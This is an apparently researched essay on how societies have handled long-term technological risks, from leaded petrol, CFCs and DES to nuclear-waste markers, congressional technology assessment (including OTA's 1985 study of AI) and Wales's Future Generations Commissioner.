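In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound added to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The fuel went on sale in the United States in 1923, when doctors already knew that lead was a poison. Five workers died after exposure to the additive at a New Jersey refinery in 1924. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public too. He expected this to happen so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. This problem became known as the Collingridge dilemma after Collingridge's book described it in 1980.

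A government committee concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but recommended further study. Companies with an interest in the additive paid for much of the research that followed, which led to the mistaken limit for safe exposure that Genus and Stirling recall. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even though none had obvious symptoms of lead poisoning.

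US regulators issued their first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to reduce smog. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead doesn't break down, so some of the lead those cars emitted is still in the soil beside old roads.

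### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants around 1930. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the refrigerants they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans.

CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. F. S. Rowland and M. Molina warned of this danger in 1974. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. Both acted on a theory before the strongest evidence came in 1985, when Joe Farman and his colleagues reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments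 agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the first warning.

The ozone history is the most encouraging of the three, but luck played a large part in it. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". Scientists working on something else discovered the ozone loss by accident, which the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* calls hardly reassuring about deliberate monitoring. The treaty also did not end the problem for people born later. In *Unfinished business of ozone protection* (2007), Farman rejected the popular belief that the ozone layer had been saved.

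Before 1974, scientists had not recognised that an ozone hole was possible. However, the European Environment Agency points out that they knew CFCs were artificial, long-lasting and able to spread around the world. Any problem CFCs caused would therefore take many years to go away. Regulators could have used these properties to decide which chemicals to watch, without predicting what would go wrong. The usefulness of such a test would depend on how many harmless chemicals it also picked out, and on what people would use instead.

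### DES

Diethylstilboestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that chemists first made in 1938. Doctors began giving it to pregnant women in the 1940s because they believed it prevented miscarriage. A French researcher had already reported in 1938 that a synthetic oestrogen caused breast tumours in male mice, which gave some reason for concern. In 1953 a trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors continued to prescribe it.

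Doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women, and it harmed some of the daughters they were carrying. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston investigated eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the disease. Later that year the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

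The European Environment Agency describes the harm DES did to the next generation as a "complete surprise". Tumours in mice suggested a risk to the women who took the drug, but gave little reason to expect cancer in their daughters 20 years later. Doctors could have prevented much of the harm without foreseeing it. If they had stopped prescribing DES in 1953 because it did not work, they would have prevented 18 more years of prenatal exposure. One of the agency's 12 lessons is to examine a technology's claimed benefits as carefully as its risks.

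### Where the time went

| Case | First warning | Strong evidence | Main action | Warning to evidence | Evidence to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | 1979 | 1996 | 54 years | 17 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | 11 years | 2 years |
| DES, US | 1938 | 1971 | 1971 | 33 years | Under 1 year |

All these dates depend on judgement. Counting the first US limits on leaded petrol as the main action would cut the total delay from 71 years to 48. For CFCs, the delay could be counted from 1970, when people first feared for the ozone layer, but at that time they suspected supersonic aircraft.

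In each case, most of the delay came between the first warning and strong evidence. Once the evidence was strong, regulators acted within about two years on CFCs and DES. Leaded petrol was the only case in which they took much longer. The hard question is therefore what regulators should do when a warning is plausible but the evidence is weak. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had to answer that question about their own research on recombinant DNA.

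### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that adding new genes to laboratory bacteria might create new diseases. Leading researchers called for a moratorium, and on 24 February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met near Asilomar State Beach in California (Greenfieldboyce 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for potentially more dangerous experiments. For the riskiest experiments, the safeguards included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

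The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience and new experiments made the feared accidents look less likely. Laboratories around the world have since used the technique routinely without causing the epidemics some had worried about.

Asilomar's admirers consider it good foresight because the scientists paused before anybody was hurt and chose precautions that regulators could loosen as they learned more. A critic could argue that the warning was largely a false alarm that delayed useful research. Both can be right, since the pause was a reasonable response to what the scientists knew in 1975, even if the danger was much smaller than they feared. Relaxing the rules gradually also allowed regulators to find out whether the danger was real.

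Another objection is that scientists made the decision themselves. The 2025 essay *Taking responsibility* contends that Asilomar's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves. This may have protected their independence for a time, but the essay argues that it ultimately bred distrust. The organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which arguably mattered more to later generations than a laboratory accident did. A broader group met in February 2025, and its agenda included biological weapons, AI and the use of engineered organisms outside containment, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

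### Ten thousand years in New Mexico

Planners know from the start that nuclear waste will remain hazardous for a long time. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores waste from the US nuclear weapons programme about 650 metres underground, in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Federal rules required its planners to consider the next 10,000 years, but let them assume that the site would be guarded for no more than the first 100. After that, the main danger was that people who did not know about the waste would drill into it.

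Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed the safety of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, asked 16 experts to estimate the danger that future people would unknowingly intrude on the site. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how the panel worked. Professional societies, government agencies and public interest groups nominated candidates from fields such as law, physics, agriculture and futures research. An outside committee chose the members and divided them into four teams. The teams toured the site and were trained to express their beliefs as probabilities. Each team then chose its own method for working out what future societies might do there.

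One of the two Washington teams broke the question into parts. It thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the prices of oil, gas and minerals would more than double within 200 years. If they did, and no effective government prevented it, the chance of drilling for gas in the area was 40 per cent. Otherwise it was 20 per cent. The chance that government control would fail was also 20 per cent. Together these give

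(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.068,

or about 7 per cent. Sandia's analysts then made a slip. In calculating the average number of boreholes they used 0.272, which is the result of multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that control would *succeed*. This made the average four times too high.

A borehole in the area could still miss the waste. The four teams put the chance that people looking for resources would reach it within the 10,000 years at roughly 1, 4, 7 and 20 per cent, although they defined the activities differently. Members of the same team could disagree even more. Three members of the Boston team estimated how often people might drill wells to dispose of other waste, and their estimates implied chances of intrusion of 1, 29 and 82 per cent. The three gave no reasons, and Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these figures than in the rest of the team's work.

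Hora and colleagues called the findings speculative and thought the discussion might be worth more than the numbers. The teams doubted that the United States would control the site for 10,000 years. They also saw that partial memory could be more dangerous than none, because people who knew something was buried there, but not what it was, might dig for it. Two teams suggested considering leaving the site unmarked, since markers might attract intruders. Sandia used the probabilities in its safety calculations anyway. Neill (1995), in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment*, argued that the probabilities were improperly obtained and led the assessors to underestimate how much radioactive material could escape.

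A second panel designed the markers. Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993), in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, report that it had 13 members in two teams, including anthropologists, linguists, materials scientists and astronomers. Both teams proposed huge earth banks, inscribed stone monoliths and buried messages. They chose cheap local materials so that later people would have little reason to steal them. The warnings would appear in several languages and at several levels of detail, with star maps showing when the site had closed. But one team wanted a central structure with the fullest explanation, while the other wanted the design to suggest that the centre held nothing valuable.

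The members of the first team put the chance that their markers would last 10,000 years at between 50 and 85 per cent. The second team's estimates ranged from 40 to 85 per cent, depending on the surrounding society's level of technology. Every member of the first team thought the markers would be less likely to survive in an advanced society than in one with little technology, partly because an advanced society might remove them. The second team thought the markers would be more likely to survive in an advanced society.

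If the markers have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and the yearly risk is constant, their chance of being destroyed each year is about one in 20,000. Surviving monuments and long-lived religions cannot justify a figure that low, because many other monuments and religions disappeared.

Nobody can score these estimates yet, because the 10,000 years have barely begun and workers will install the markers only when the repository closes. Even at the end of the period, an observer would learn little from a single site. If nobody had drilled into the waste, that would favour the 1 per cent estimate over the 20 per cent estimate by only 1.24 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.80). Researchers can test parts of the work much sooner, and both marker teams recommended testing whether people from different cultures understand the messages.

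### Having a warning and acting on it

In its first set of cases, the European Environment Agency found that adequate information about hazards often existed well before regulators took decisive action, usually by years or decades and sometimes by more than a century. Britain received clear warnings about asbestos from 1898 onwards, and methods for monitoring workers' health existed, but nobody used them systematically. In the 1960s a British committee under Michael Swann anticipated many of the later problems with antibiotic resistance from farm animals, but researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

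But this conclusion depends on how the agency chose its cases. The Cambridge Network notes that the cases in the first volume were ones where later evidence had justified the original concern. A historian who knows that a chemical caused cancer can search old journals for the one paper that suggested it might, and may not notice how many similar papers were wrong.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new chemicals are harmful, and that scientists issue early warnings about 45 of the harmful ones and 190 of the others. A book about the 50 harmful chemicals would report that 90 per cent of them had early warnings, and readers might conclude that regulators had missed obvious dangers. Yet only 45 of the 235 warnings, or 19 per cent, were right. Regulators needed this second figure at the time, but it can't be worked out from case histories of harmful chemicals alone.

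The choice of authors may have added to the problem. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the first volume's authors had taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Needleman co-wrote the one on leaded petrol in the second volume. They knew the evidence very well, but they had also been on the side that turned out to be right. For the second volume, the agency gave authors the same seven questions and had other experts review the chapters.

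In that volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner also examined 88 cases in which critics had claimed that regulators acted against a risk that did not exist, as The Nature Institute reports. They judged only a few to be false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. One of the clearest false alarms was the swine flu of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused a rare paralysis in a small number of them.

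Hansen and Tickner's work gives good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but it does not show what share of all warnings are false. Critics of regulation collect cases in which governments acted. They have little reason to record a mistaken warning that everybody ignored, so most of the 190 false warnings in the example would never be listed. Hansen and Tickner also had to decide how to classify risks that were still in dispute, and a reader less sympathetic to precaution might count more of those as false alarms.

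The selection problem does less to weaken the claim that regulators are slow once the evidence is strong. The 17 years between Needleman's study and the US ban on leaded petrol were too long, regardless of how many warnings about other chemicals were wrong. But a book about late lessons will include more slow responses than quick ones. The German maker of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, by contrast withdrew it in November 1961, within two weeks of a doctor's warning. We therefore know that governments have often failed to act on good evidence, but not how often they have succeeded.

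Regulators can also respond to a weak warning with something between inaction and a ban, such as funding research. According to the European Environment Agency, British officials cited a lack of evidence that "mad cow disease" posed certain dangers when nobody was looking for that evidence. The disease was identified in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves did not start until 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. A government that received all 235 warnings in the example could not sensibly ban every chemical to stop 45, but it could pay for research on each, starting with those that would be hardest to remove from the environment.

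## The record of public technology assessment offices

Few legislators have the time or training to decide which weak warnings deserve further research. The US Congress gave part of this job to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in 1995. Its reports are now old enough to compare with later events, but very few people have made the comparison.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

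The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Act's supporters also disliked relying on executive agencies for technical advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Representative Chuck Mosher complained during the House debate that those agencies left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

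OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties in each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate. Most requests for studies came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party. The board decided which studies went ahead and reviewed the major ones before release.

For each major study, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, which met two or three times. The office's publication *The OTA Legacy* explains that the staff wanted a wide range of views from these panels rather than a consensus, which is often the aim of a Delphi survey. The staff wrote the report, outside experts reviewed it, and the process took one to two years.

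OTA's reports compared options without recommending one. If the Senate committee had asked about the 90-day wait, for example, OTA might have compared it with a shorter wait, independent inspections and no new law. It would have explained the advantages and drawbacks of each.

When OTA closed on 29 September 1995, it had about 200 staff and had produced some 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop records as well as full assessments.

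The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was less of an early-warning system than the 1972 act suggests. A 1995 history in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* argues that Congress kept tight control of the office and turned it into an information agency that answered requests. Committees usually ask about the bills in front of them. A study could cover an effect that would appear in 50 years if it bore on such a bill, but nobody had the specific job of looking for such effects.

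### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government. Vary Coates, a former OTA employee, wrote in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that the party's leaders wanted to show they would start with Congress itself. OTA's budget in its last full year was $21.3 million, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices.

Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, acknowledged that the office had done a good job but argued that other agencies did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that each had a different role. The General Accounting Office employed auditors, the Congressional Research Service answered members' questions, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated costs. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate's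 appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm that agency. In the end Congress paid only for an orderly closure.

Critics also complained that OTA was slow. A two-year study requested on the first day of a Congress would arrive as that Congress ended. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that OTA's reports too often came well after the decisions. Its defenders pointed out that the staff also gave briefings and testimony, and Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. Lasting usefulness would not have helped a member who needed an answer before a vote in 1986, but it is a better defence of reports on recurring problems, such as oil spills. OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

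The most damaging charge was partisanship. Keiper (2005) writes in *Science and Congress* that Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of comparable agencies, but accused some staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's creation until 1995, so Republicans had reason to distrust even a board split evenly between the parties.

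Sclove makes a different objection in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, that no assessment can be fully objective because somebody has to choose which effects to study and how to frame them. He also criticised OTA for sometimes overlooking ethical questions and how separate technologies might interact. An even split between parties cannot correct such omissions, because a report can treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still leave out people who will be born in 2070.

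In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber examines how OTA tried to survive among these pressures. He compares OTA with Congress's other support agencies and relates experts' strategies to the structure of the institution they serve. OTA's clients belonged to both parties, so its staff had good reason to avoid taking sides. An early director, Russell Peterson, lasted less than a year because Congress disliked the direction he took, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). His successor, John Gibbons, kept OTA out of controversy, and by 1991 it was highly credible with both parties.

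However, OTA's neutrality did not prevent Congress from closing it. Bimber observed that its contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". The Congressional Budget Office, for example, has to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, but no bill had to wait for a report from OTA. Members could therefore close OTA without disrupting votes, even if they valued its work.

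### How much influence it had

The fullest case for OTA's influence comes from a supporter, Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican member of its board, who published a tribute, *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), the day before the office closed. He wrote that OTA staff had at times testified to committees more than once a week, and that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. He did not identify any bill that would have been different without the study.

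The critics' evidence was no better than the supporters'. Senator Jim Sasser said in 1979 that, according to colleagues, most OTA studies were gathering dust in a warehouse. Shortly before, a House subcommittee had held oversight hearings and concluded that OTA was essential and that Congress relied on its work. Sasser and the subcommittee both relied mainly on what people in Congress said about the reports. A stronger test would follow a sample of studies from request to vote and compare the bills they addressed with similar bills on which OTA had done no work.

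Published counts of OTA's outside participants differ. OTA's own history gives nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants a year, while Houghton mentions up to 1,500 leaders in some years. The two may have counted different kinds of participants, but neither explains its figure.

Coates made a more modest claim than Houghton. She wrote that a report occasionally had a clear effect on a decision, as in the missile-shield controversy, but that reports more often influenced journalists and constituents, who then influenced Congress. This is plausible, though such indirect influence makes OTA's contribution very hard to separate from everyone else's.

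### Two predictions to check

Houghton also claimed that OTA's studies between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that the collapse of the Soviet bloc's planned economies was inevitable. He was writing after the collapse and quoted no passage that gave a date or a probability. Correctly identifying serious weaknesses in the Soviet economy would have been a much smaller achievement than predicting the collapse.

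OTA's work on the missile shield is easier to check. In a 1984 study for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later US secretary of defence, judged a near-perfect defence too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Specialists from the missile-defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the study's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three other analysts to review it, and they advised against withdrawing it. The Heritage Foundation complained that the reviewers were unsympathetic to the shield.

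The United States ended the programme in its original form in 1993, without having built a near-perfect defence. This fits Carter's judgement but does not prove it, because the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the reason to fund the programme. If Coates is right that OTA's work affected the debate, that work may also have helped bring about the result it predicted.

### What it wrote about artificial intelligence in 1985

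An essay republished by Bunk, a history website, suggests that if OTA had survived, it could have flagged the risks of generative AI before ChatGPT became public in 2022. Nobody can test that claim, but OTA did assess AI as one of four case studies in a February 1985 report on information technology research.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* warned that people often exaggerated what AI could do, and that the field had already been through several waves of optimism and disappointment. Companies were beginning to sell *expert systems*, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. These programs usually contained fewer than 2,000 rules, worked only in narrow fields and had no common sense. OTA asked whether AI could meet the hopes of industry and the military, or whether "expensive failures"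 would cast doubt on the whole field.

Such failures followed within a few years. OTA had named three American companies that sold computers designed for AI programming. Demand for these machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. Two of the three went bankrupt, Lisp Machine that year and Symbolics in 1993. Many companies also gave up their expert systems, which were costly to maintain.

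OTA deserves only some credit for the warning, because it raised the possibility of failure without giving a probability. Anyone who assumed that the pattern of hope and disappointment would continue could have said the same, so the warning does not clearly beat that simple baseline.

Its treatment of military AI was more specific. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) planned to spend $600 million over five years on projects that included unmanned vehicles, and to demonstrate important military uses within ten years. OTA contrasted this with the Moon landings, which it saw mainly as an engineering problem, because DARPA's plan needed scientific breakthroughs whose timing and nature nobody could predict. DARPA gave up its experimental land vehicle in the late 1980s. Driverless vehicles first completed DARPA's desert race in 2005, more than 20 years after the plan.

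OTA also expected "some progress over the next decade" in recognising continuous speech. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling dictation software that let people speak without pausing between words, although each user had to train it first. Whether OTA was right depends on what counts as "some progress", and Mullins's team had the same difficulty with other old forecasts.

OTA was least cautious in the report when it repeated other people's forecasts. Two market research firms expected annual sales of AI products to rise from about $70 million in 1983 to between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s. That would require annual growth of roughly 43 to 62 per cent for ten years. OTA noted that experts would dispute the firms' broad definition of AI, but it still used the forecasts to describe the technology's commercial potential. The highest forecast was more than three times the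 lowest, and legislators should have seen from that gap how little the firms knew.

The report's view of the longer run matters more to a reader in 2026. OTA described an AI system's knowledge mainly as facts and rules that people had to write down in a form a computer could use, and it thought that machines with common sense would need new ways of representing such knowledge. The language models of the 2020s instead learn from huge quantities of text. OTA called machines with common sense and the ability to learn "speculative", which was fair in 1985, but the report gave legislators no idea of when that might change or how they would notice.

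The case study did recognise that the consequences could be profound. It mentions the replacement of people in skilled work, dependence on automated systems that might fail, and competition between machines and human intellect. It also raises the question of how much responsibility scientists have for the effects of what they create. But it covers these issues in a few sentences and does not say how long any of the effects might last.

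That was partly because OTA wrote its reports to answer questions from committees. According to OTA, the House committees had asked about the state of research. The staff therefore wrote mostly about funding, equipment and the shortage of trained researchers. If a committee had asked what machines that outperformed people would mean for the next three generations, the staff would have written a different report, but no evidence from 1985 shows whether they would have answered that question well.

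### The Government Accountability Office

After 1995 the job of assessing technology for Congress passed gradually to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes and was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study technologies that identify travellers by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments. OTA had released up to 55 reports in a single year, although many were not full assessments.

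In 2019 GAO set up a larger team for science and technology, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. Its director, John Neumann, told Washington Monthly that the team probably had limited influence on the CHIPS and Science Act, a major law on semiconductors and research (*How Congress Got Smart on Tech*, 2023). His judgement carries more weight than most claims about influence because he had good reason to claim more.

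Two evaluations shaped the new arrangement. GAO conducted the first, which concluded in 2003 that Congress would benefit from its own capacity for technology assessment. GAO expected to provide that service, so it had a stake in the conclusion.

The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organisation, carried out the second evaluation in 2019. It found that the number of congressional committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people to read and use an assessment. It recommended strengthening GAO's team and creating an office to help Congress absorb scientific advice and do horizon scanning, which no agency expressly claimed as its job. The academy did not consider reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO. Both evaluations dealt with what Congress needed and who should provide it, and neither checked past assessments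 against later events.

### European offices

Houghton listed Germany, Britain, Denmark and the European Community among those that had copied or adapted OTA's approach. Their parliaments changed the design in ways that avoid some of its problems.

| Office | Started | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| STOA, European Parliament | 1987 | A panel of members chooses topics and commissions studies from outside researchers |
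| POST, UK Parliament | 1989 | Staff write short briefings, usually about four pages long, which outside experts review |
| TAB, German Bundestag | 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe carries out long studies for a parliamentary committee |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Staff organise expert studies and panels of ordinary citizens |

Short briefings help POST avoid reporting too late, but they leave less room to trace effects over several decades. TAB's researchers work outside parliament, while members of parliament choose the questions they study. Finland went further and gave its parliament a permanent Committee for the Future.

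The Danish board became known for the *consensus conference*. About 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a technology study it over two weekends and choose the questions they want answered. They then question experts in public and write a report they can all agree on. OTA's panels consisted mostly of experts and representatives of organised groups, so the Danish method answers part of Sclove's criticism. The citizens can also object to how experts have framed a problem. But later generations can't take part, so an organiser who wants their interests represented has to ask the citizens to consider them.

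The Danish state stopped funding the Danish Board of Technology in 2012, and the board continued as an independent non-profit foundation. Like OTA, it lost its funding despite being admired abroad. Bimber's explanation for OTA's weakness seems to fit here too, since Danish legislators could pass laws without the board.

A 2004 European review of assessment methods tried to define what such offices achieve by distinguishing three kinds of impact: increasing people's knowledge, changing their opinions and prompting them to act. This standard is more realistic than expecting each report to change a law, but it makes failure harder to detect, because almost any report increases somebody's knowledge. A report can have any of these impacts even if its predictions are wrong. Assessment institutes took part in the project, so the field was to a large extent evaluating itself.

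### Two recent assessments of AI

In April 2025 GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on the environment and people. GAO found that training and using these models can consume a lot of energy and water, but that companies generally do not report the details. It also examined how people could be affected by unsafe systems, weak data privacy and cybersecurity, unintended bias and a lack of accountability. Like OTA, it offered policymakers a set of options, including leaving things as they are.

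The assessment dealt mostly with the present and the next few years. Part of it also bears on people not yet born, intentionally or not, because carbon dioxide from power stations will affect them. But none of the five risks to people is defined by how long the harm would last, so the list does not separate short-lived harms, such as a biased program that a company can replace next year, from lasting ones, such as a loss of accountability that persists for a century.

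POST's work from the same year is narrower. In January 2025 it published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare, one about opportunities and practical problems and the other about ethics and regulation. Both concern patients and health services now or in the near future. Later patients may benefit if Parliament regulates the tools well, but the briefings were not designed to estimate effects across generations.

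GAO also said it was hard to make definitive statements about generative AI, because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical details. More time will not solve the disclosure problem, but Congress has a legal means of addressing it. It never repealed the 1972 act, which allows OTA's board to subpoena documents. To use that power on AI companies, Congress would have to fund the office again and appoint a new board. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

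## The record of bodies that speak for future generations

Technology assessment offices mostly answer the questions that legislators ask them. A few parliaments have gone further and created a commissioner or committee to raise the interests of people not yet born, whether or not anybody asks. These bodies do little forecasting of their own. Their job is to make governments take account of long-run effects, so the main test for them is influence. Four of them differ widely in how far they could obstruct a government:

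| Body | Active | Delay a bill | Go to court | Investigate or review | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Yes, in practice | No | Could demand information | Parliament appointed no successor |
| Hungary's commissioner | 2008–2011 | No | Could join environmental cases | Investigated complaints | Became a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
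| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | No | No | Answers a government report each term | Still active |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | No | No | Can review public bodies | Still active |

### Israel, Hungary and Finland

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge of its commission. He could give an opinion on bills and ask for time to prepare it, which in practice let him delay bills that the government wanted to pass quickly. No single bill has become the standard example of his influence, partly because when a minister amends a bill to avoid a delay, there is no vote to show why it changed. Most accounts of the commission's successes come from Shoham and his staff.

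Hungary's first commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, investigated complaints from the public and commented on draft laws. He opposed a straw-burning power station planned at Szerencs, beside the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site, and it was never built. Supporters credit him with stopping it, but local winemakers and conservationists were fighting it too, so the outcome does not show that he made the difference. In 2012 Hungary merged its specialist commissioners into one ombudsman's office, where a deputy now covers future generations.

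Finland's committee has 17 members of parliament, who advise and seldom handle legislation. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future and the committee replies. The committee's clearest achievement is keeping this exchange going for three decades, which is good evidence of a lasting routine but not evidence that any law changed as a result. Wales's commissioner wants the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, to set up a similar committee, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*.

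### What the Welsh act requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner and placed duties on public bodies. As the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) explains, these bodies must do as much as they can towards seven goals, including a healthier, more equal and more prosperous Wales. They must also meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The Act sets out five "ways of working": thinking long-term, preventing problems, considering the goals together, collaborating, and involving the people affected. It now covers 55 public bodies, including councils and health boards.

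The Act also requires ministers to publish a Future Trends report within 12 months of each Senedd election, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). The last election was in May 2026, so the next report is due by May 2027. The commissioner's office helps with the report through Hwb Dyfodol, a network that trains public bodies in foresight.

Sophie Howe became the first commissioner in 2016, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. They have mostly given advice. Their strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to review how a public body is safeguarding later generations. The body must take part, supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

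By March 2026 only Howe had used this power, and only twice. One of her reviews examined the Welsh Government, which then committed to an improvement plan. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think-tank, told the Senedd committee it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe replied that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) lists Walker's first review, Project Ynni, named after the Welsh word for energy.

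Reviews are expensive, and the Welsh Government controls the commissioner's budget. Howe's office used to build up reserves to pay for reviews, but Walker told the committee that new accounting rules had stopped this. The economist Calvin Jones put the office's budget at £1.6 million a year, compared with almost £30 billion for the public sector it is meant to guide.

### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision linked to the Act is the refusal in June 2019 to build the M4 relief road. The road would have been a 14-mile, six-lane motorway across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland near Newport. In her *Proof of evidence* to the public inquiry, Howe argued that building it was not in the best interests of future generations. The inspector who ran the inquiry concluded instead that the road was in the public interest and that opponents had overstated the environmental harm.

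Mark Drakeford, then first minister, rejected the road anyway. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Browne's *M4 relief road plans dropped* (2019), that the cabinet found the cost unacceptable. It had risen to more than £1.6 billion. He also gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had, according to AOL's *M4 relief road plans axed* (2019), and BBC News (2019) reported that he would have rejected the road on those grounds even if money had not been a problem.

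In October 2026, Walker still credited the Act with helping to protect habitats and prevent "huge costs being handed to future generations", as Emily Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. The evidence for this is thin, because any government could refuse an expensive road through a protected wetland without such a law. BBC News pointed to a change of leader, since Drakeford had always been less keen on the road than his predecessor, Carwyn Jones. The Act was in force under both men, so it cannot by itself explain why one pursued the road and the other dropped it. Howe and the government also still disagreed fundamentally over how to interpret the Act, as Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*.

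The Act probably gave the road's opponents a stronger argument, and they had an official ally in Howe, but nobody can show that either was decisive. Howe was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee how hard it is to prove that the Act caused any particular decision.

The refusal has lasted so far. In 2025 the Senedd voted down an attempt to revive the road, and the Plaid Cymru government that took office in 2026 has also ruled it out. By Collingridge's test, refusing was the easier choice to correct, because a later government could still approve the road, whereas Drakeford expected building it to damage the historic landscape permanently.

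### Ten years of results

The auditor general, who examines how public bodies apply the Act, published his second assessment in April 2025. He found that the Act was changing conversations and some decisions, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. Audit Wales summarised the findings by saying the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The health system still had progress to make, which matters because it spends about half of the Welsh budget. The auditor general had recommended in 2020 that the government review the Act, but this had not led to the action he had hoped for.

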